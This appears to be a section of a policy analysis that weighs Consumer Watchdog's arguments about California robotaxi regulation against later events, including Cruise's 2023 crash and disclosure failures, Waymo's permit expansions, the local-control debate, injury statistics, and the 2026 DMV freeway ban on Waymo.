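Consumer Watchdog had complained that regulators knew only what the companies chose to tell them, and the crash strongly supports that complaint. Cruise did not file the DMV's collision report for self-driving cars because it understood that a car running under a deployment permit was exempt. Requiring that report would not have been enough, though. NHTSA required a full description of the crash, and Cruise still left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Regulators also needed quick access to the car's own video and data, and penalties large enough to deter companies from withholding information.

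The incident reports the group wanted would have been much less likely to reveal the fault. They were about stalled cars, wrong turn signals and blocked fire engines. The fault appeared when a car hit a person lying in the road and its software misjudged where she was. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so there was probably no earlier case to report.

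Records of what the cars did after minor collisions would have been more useful, because a regulator who saw them might have asked how a car checked that nobody was underneath before it pulled over. Cruise's January 2024 settlement offer included better reporting on collisions and on the maneuvers its cars used to reach a safe stop. Consumer Watchdog's August statements did not ask for anything that specific.

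Reporting small incidents may also have an indirect benefit. The former executive Luu quoted argued that companies learn to handle incidents by dealing with many small ones, and become terrible at it if they can cover those up until a big one happens. This is one person's opinion, but it fits Cruise's behavior on October 3, when more than 200 employees passed through its online crisis room and nobody took charge of telling the regulators.

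The DMV stepped in, as Houck had said it could, but it took 22 days, 11 of them after it had received the full video. Cruise's safety and engineering staff had asked about grounding the fleet on the afternoon of October 3, but Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused. Cruise cars with the same fault kept carrying passengers for more than three weeks. The power to suspend a permit protects people much less when the company is slow to disclose what happened.

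A no vote in August might not have prevented the crash on Market Street, because Cruise could run driverless trips without a fare regardless of the vote, and this car was empty. It might have kept the fleet smaller, which would have made a crash like this one less likely.

The crash also does not prove the group's broader claim that robotaxis cannot operate on city streets. A human driver caused the first collision, and Cruise's engineers could fix the fault that led to the dragging. Cruise said its simulations showed that one of its cars in the Nissan's place would have avoided the woman. This is plausible because the Cruise car tracked her accurately until the Nissan hit her, but Cruise ran the simulations itself and published the result the day it lost its permits.

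The crash provided almost no evidence about whether Waymo's cars were safe. Waymo used different software and maps, so a mislabeled lane in Cruise's map was no reason to refuse Waymo a permit, though it was a good reason to ask how Waymo's cars decide whether to stay put after hitting someone. In February 2026, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles* used Waymo as a benchmark, contrasting Nuro's record with that of Waymo's test cars, which went nearly 20,000 miles between disengagements.

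## Waymo's expansion and the question of local control

Consumer Watchdog made its clearest statement on what cities should be able to do about driverless cars in August 2017, when Chicago's City Council was considering an ordinance to ban them until the federal government enacted enforceable safety standards. Consumer Watchdog backed the ban in written testimony. It would have allowed testing if the company held a city permit, kept a trained driver behind a steering wheel and brake pedal, and published reports on crashes and disengagements. Simpson argued that no government knows local roads better than a city's own. He said a council, unlike officials in Washington, could identify places that "pose special dangers, such as school zones and highways under construction".

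The same reasoning would count against leaving the decision to California's state agencies, but the group did not use it in 2023. It asked the CPUC to refuse Cruise and Waymo, but did not ask it to share its authority with San Francisco. In Consumer Watchdog's press release the day before the vote, Kloczko warned that "Los Angeles is next". He was urging the state to slow down and did not propose a role for Los Angeles.

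Consumer Watchdog's later statements on robotaxis are mostly about Uber. In *Consumer Alert Warns CA Voters Not To Sign Uber’s ‘License to Kill’*, from December 2025, Court attacked Uber's ballot measure to limit lawyers' fees and medical damages in car crash cases. He contrasted Uber with other companies that had put significant money, time and testing into their robotaxis, presumably with Waymo in mind. A longer report in March 2026 accepted that autonomous vehicles were already on American roads and might be the future of transportation (Consumer Watchdog, 2026). In 2023, Kloczko had written that robotaxis could not operate on city streets at all. The group now mainly wanted injured people to keep their right to sue.

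The group takes no position on city powers in the March 2026 report, which appears to be its last substantial statement on robotaxis. It is therefore unknown whether the group would still support a ban like Chicago's.

### Waymo's approvals from 2024 to 2026

Kloczko was right about Los Angeles. On March 1, 2024, less than seven months after the vote, CPUC staff allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides in parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula. The commissioners did not vote on this expansion. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0002* (2024), commissioners vote on a company's first application for driverless service. If the DMV later approves a larger operational design domain, the company sends the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan, which staff can approve if it is complete and reasonable.

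Waymo has used this route three times since the August 2023 vote:

| Approved | New area | Protests | Responses in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 (commissioners' vote) | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 1 | 38 |
| March 2024 | Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the Peninsula | 5 | 81 |
| May 2025 | San José, more of the Peninsula | 0 | 23 |
| August 2026 | More of Northern and Southern California | 2 | 29 |

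Consumer Watchdog is not among the protesters or the supporters in any of the three staff decisions.

The 2024 protests came from Los Angeles's transportation department, San Mateo County, the city of South San Francisco, San Francisco's county transportation authority and a taxi workers' group. The taxi workers asked the CPUC to wait until it had new rules, as Consumer Watchdog had asked the previous August. CPUC staff rejected all five protests, saying that policy questions belonged in the commission's rulemaking, where the reporting rules Shiroma had proposed in May 2023 were still under consideration. In 2026 staff gave objectors in San Diego much the same answer and referred them to a newer rulemaking.

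Staff could hardly rewrite the commission's rules while processing one company's application. But as a result, Waymo's territory expanded three times while its critics had to take their objections to a separate, much slower process.

Several local officials were angry about the March 2024 approval. Janice Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, called it "a dangerous decision", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024). Several of the protesters asked for a review, and the commissioners unanimously upheld the approval on June 20.

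*County of San Mateo's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19150* (2024) then made a more careful legal argument. Staff may approve a request on their own only if it needs a technical check, with no real discretion. The county argued that deciding whether a safety plan is "reasonable" takes judgment, so the commissioners should have held a hearing and taken evidence. This seems a fair reading of the word, though the county had not helped its case by first claiming that Waymo had not talked with its leaders, then acknowledging that the company had met three supervisors and the county executive. The approval stayed in force, and in October 2024 the CPUC's *Order Denying Rehearing of Resolution TL-19150* (2024) rejected Los Angeles's request for a rehearing.

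In San José, by contrast, nobody protested, and Mayor Matt Mahan was one of the 23 supporters named in the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0003* (2025). Some local supporters looked forward to having another way to get around during the 2026 Super Bowl and World Cup. Not all cities would have used local control to keep robotaxis out.

San Diego's regional transit agency cited a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco when it warned that stalled Waymo cars could block its buses and trolley tracks. It wanted cities and counties to have a say in whether the service came at all. The agency also regulates taxis, and its taxi advisory committee warned that drivers would lose their jobs to a service that faced less local oversight. CPUC staff ruled that none of these objections was a valid ground for protest, according to the *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).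 However, the outage was probably one reason staff had asked Waymo in May, as part of their review, for more detail on how it would protect riders and the public during a major disruption.

### SB 915 and the patchwork objection

Another reason Los Angeles's transportation department wanted the CPUC to wait in 2024 was a pending state bill, SB 915. State Senator Dave Cortese of San José had introduced it that January to establish local control, the power of a city or county to set its own rules for robotaxis, such as fleet caps, hours and fines. The bill would have let cities issue their own permits to driverless car companies, according to KTVU Fox 2's *California 'Waymo' bill aims to give cities more authority*. A company would then have needed permission from a city as well as from the DMV and the CPUC. In its *Draft Resolution TL-19150*, the CPUC said that a pending bill was no reason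 to delay Waymo's request.

Supporters of the bill argued that cities have to deal with the consequences of robotaxis but have almost no influence over them. Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass had told the CPUC in November 2023 that cities like hers had "little to no input" and were already seeing significant harm and disruption, Smart Cities Dive reported. Los Angeles and San Mateo counties passed resolutions supporting the bill. David Canepa, a San Mateo County supervisor, complained to Local News Matters of "little notification, little transparency and little outreach" from Waymo.

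The main objection to local permits was that they would create a patchwork of rules. The CPUC had considered that problem in its 2020 decision and declined to give cities a veto, as Waymo reminded it in the San Diego case. The objection is strong against vetoes and local limits on hours. Waymo's service on the Peninsula crosses many small cities, so a ride could be legal where it started and illegal where it ended. The objection is weaker against a local fine for blocking a fire engine or a duty to share data with the city, because neither would prevent a car from crossing city limits. Taxi regulation also suggests that local rules can work. San Diego's regional transit agency regulates taxis, and a similar body could set robotaxi rules for several cities at once.

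A cap on fleet size is harder to judge. It would limit how many cars could stall in a city at once, which is an important concern after the 2025 outage. It would also make people wait longer for rides, and if robotaxis cause fewer injuries than human drivers, it could leave more people traveling in the more dangerous human-driven cars.

SB 915 stalled in June 2024, and Cortese pulled it from committee. Days later the commission upheld Waymo's expansion, as LAist reported. Consumer Watchdog is not among the registered supporters in the Assembly Transportation Committee's June 2024 analysis of SB 915 or in an April 2026 Senate analysis of a later bill, SB 1246. This doesn't show whether it supported or opposed either bill, since a group can hold a view without registering it.

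The state has since given local officials some narrower powers. DMV rules adopted in April 2026, which also carry out the state law AB 1777, let local emergency officials declare temporary zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Since July 1, police have also been able to cite companies for moving violations, according to LAist. San Francisco had complained in 2023 that it lacked this power.

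These powers are the same across the state, so they largely avoid the patchwork problem. They should help fire crews when a robotaxi is in the way. But a city still cannot decide how many robotaxis operate on its streets, or when.

### Injuries

Kloczko's figure of 1.3 times the national injury rate rested on two collisions, and later evidence suggests the opposite. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which auto insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars crashed at a far lower rate than human drivers over about 50 million miles. According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. These are the company's own figures and cover different kinds of crashes, so they don't simply confirm the institute's result. The gap was also narrower in San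 Francisco, the city Kloczko was writing about. Still, little, if anything, in this record supports the group's 2023 suggestion that Waymo's cars hurt more people than human drivers do.

In its March 2026 report, Consumer Watchdog argued that even the most advanced companies had not driven enough miles to prove statistically that their vehicles were safer than human drivers. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which said this would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

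This point is reasonable for deaths but weak for injuries. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A company would need to drive around 250 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars had a lower rate. Injuries are far more common. At 80 per 100 million miles, the national rate San Francisco used in 2023, the same test would take less than 4 million miles without an injury.

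No large fleet is likely to avoid injuries entirely, but 50 million miles is enough to reveal a big difference between robotaxis and human drivers. At that national rate, human drivers would have caused about 40 injuries. If the true rate for robotaxis were the same, there would be only about one chance in fifty of seeing a third fewer. This calculation assumes that injuries are independent events and that the national rate is a fair comparison, and the CPUC had good reasons to doubt the second assumption. So the argument now is mainly about which human drivers to compare the cars with, and much less about whether the cars have driven far enough.

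Consumer Watchdog also supported its claim with studies of partial automation, in which a human driver stays responsible for the car. These studies are weak evidence about driverless cars.

Waymo has also improved on disengagements, the group's preferred measure, but Consumer Watchdog's own figures show why that measure is a poor guide to safety. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went 60,682 miles between disengagements in 2025, three times as far as Waymo, but this is not enough to conclude that its cars are three times as safe.

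### Blocked streets and emergency crews

The group's complaints about blocked streets have held up much better. According to the group's March 2026 report, hundreds of driverless cars froze during the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, blocking intersections and getting in the way of emergency responders. Cruise's cars had failed in a similar way in North Beach in August 2023, but on a far smaller scale.

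Crash statistics mostly miss this kind of harm, because a stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance and leave the patient worse off without a collision. Human drivers also block streets, but seldom many at once for the same reason. Robotaxis in one fleet share software and remote staff, so a single problem can stop many of them together, and the damage grows with the size of the fleet. This is probably the best argument for letting a city cap the number of robotaxis, though Consumer Watchdog has not made it.

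Consumer Watchdog focused instead on the remote staff who help stuck cars. Some experts suspected that these workers had contributed to the stoppage. The group complained that nobody outside the companies knew how many there were, how many cars each one handled or how often they stepped in. Simpson had asked about the number of cars per monitor in 2018, and more than seven years later the group still had no answer. The group also quoted Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, who wanted federal rules to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Her proposal is more useful than anything the group asked for in August 2023 because it addresses a plausible cause of a mass stoppage.

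A CNN investigation in 2026 had similarly mixed findings on Waymo. According to Maxwell's summary in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026), the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but have also disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Large fleets can cause smaller problems as well. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, describes one author's ride in a Waymo that could not change lanes because the Waymo beside it did not make room.

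The state now collects much of the information Consumer Watchdog wanted in 2023. When the commissioners voted, nobody knew how often robotaxis stalled per mile or whether the rate was falling. The DMV's new reports on immobilized vehicles, combined with mileage data, could show both.

### The freeway order

Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides across the country. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis over the problem, as Miller reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026). Waymo's federal recall filing described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones, according to Potter. The company updated its software and returned to freeways in late July, as Holt reported in *Waymos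 are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

The fix did not last. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. Its spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reported.

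Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on ordinary streets continued at more than half a million trips a week. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV set no date for its decision.

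The order is consistent with the injury figures. Waymo's cars have done most of their driving on ordinary streets, so a good overall crash rate is weak evidence of how they behave around road workers at freeway speeds. In 2017, Consumer Watchdog had told Chicago's council that Waymo's test cars had trouble with construction zones, which at least identified a real weakness. Simpson had also cited highway construction as a danger that city officials understand best. Here a state agency recognized the danger and acted on it, and it could close every freeway in California to Waymo at once, which no city could have done.

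The order also weakens the group's claim, in its March 2026 report, that the DMV is "toothless". The group had argued that companies did not have to prove their cars were safe, and that the DMV suspended Cruise for misleading investigators, not for hitting a pedestrian. That account of the suspension was incomplete, because the DMV had also found that Cruise's cars were unsafe. The DMV had taken 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits. It acted on Waymo six days after the Route 101 incident, before anyone was injured, and required the company to show that it had fixed the problem.

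The DMV also restricted only the part of the service that concerned it. San Francisco had asked the CPUC for such limits in 2023, and the commission said they were a matter for the DMV. But the DMV's earlier restrictions and Waymo's repairs after May had not kept the cars out of work zones. The public also did not learn of the new order until November 17, six days after it took effect.
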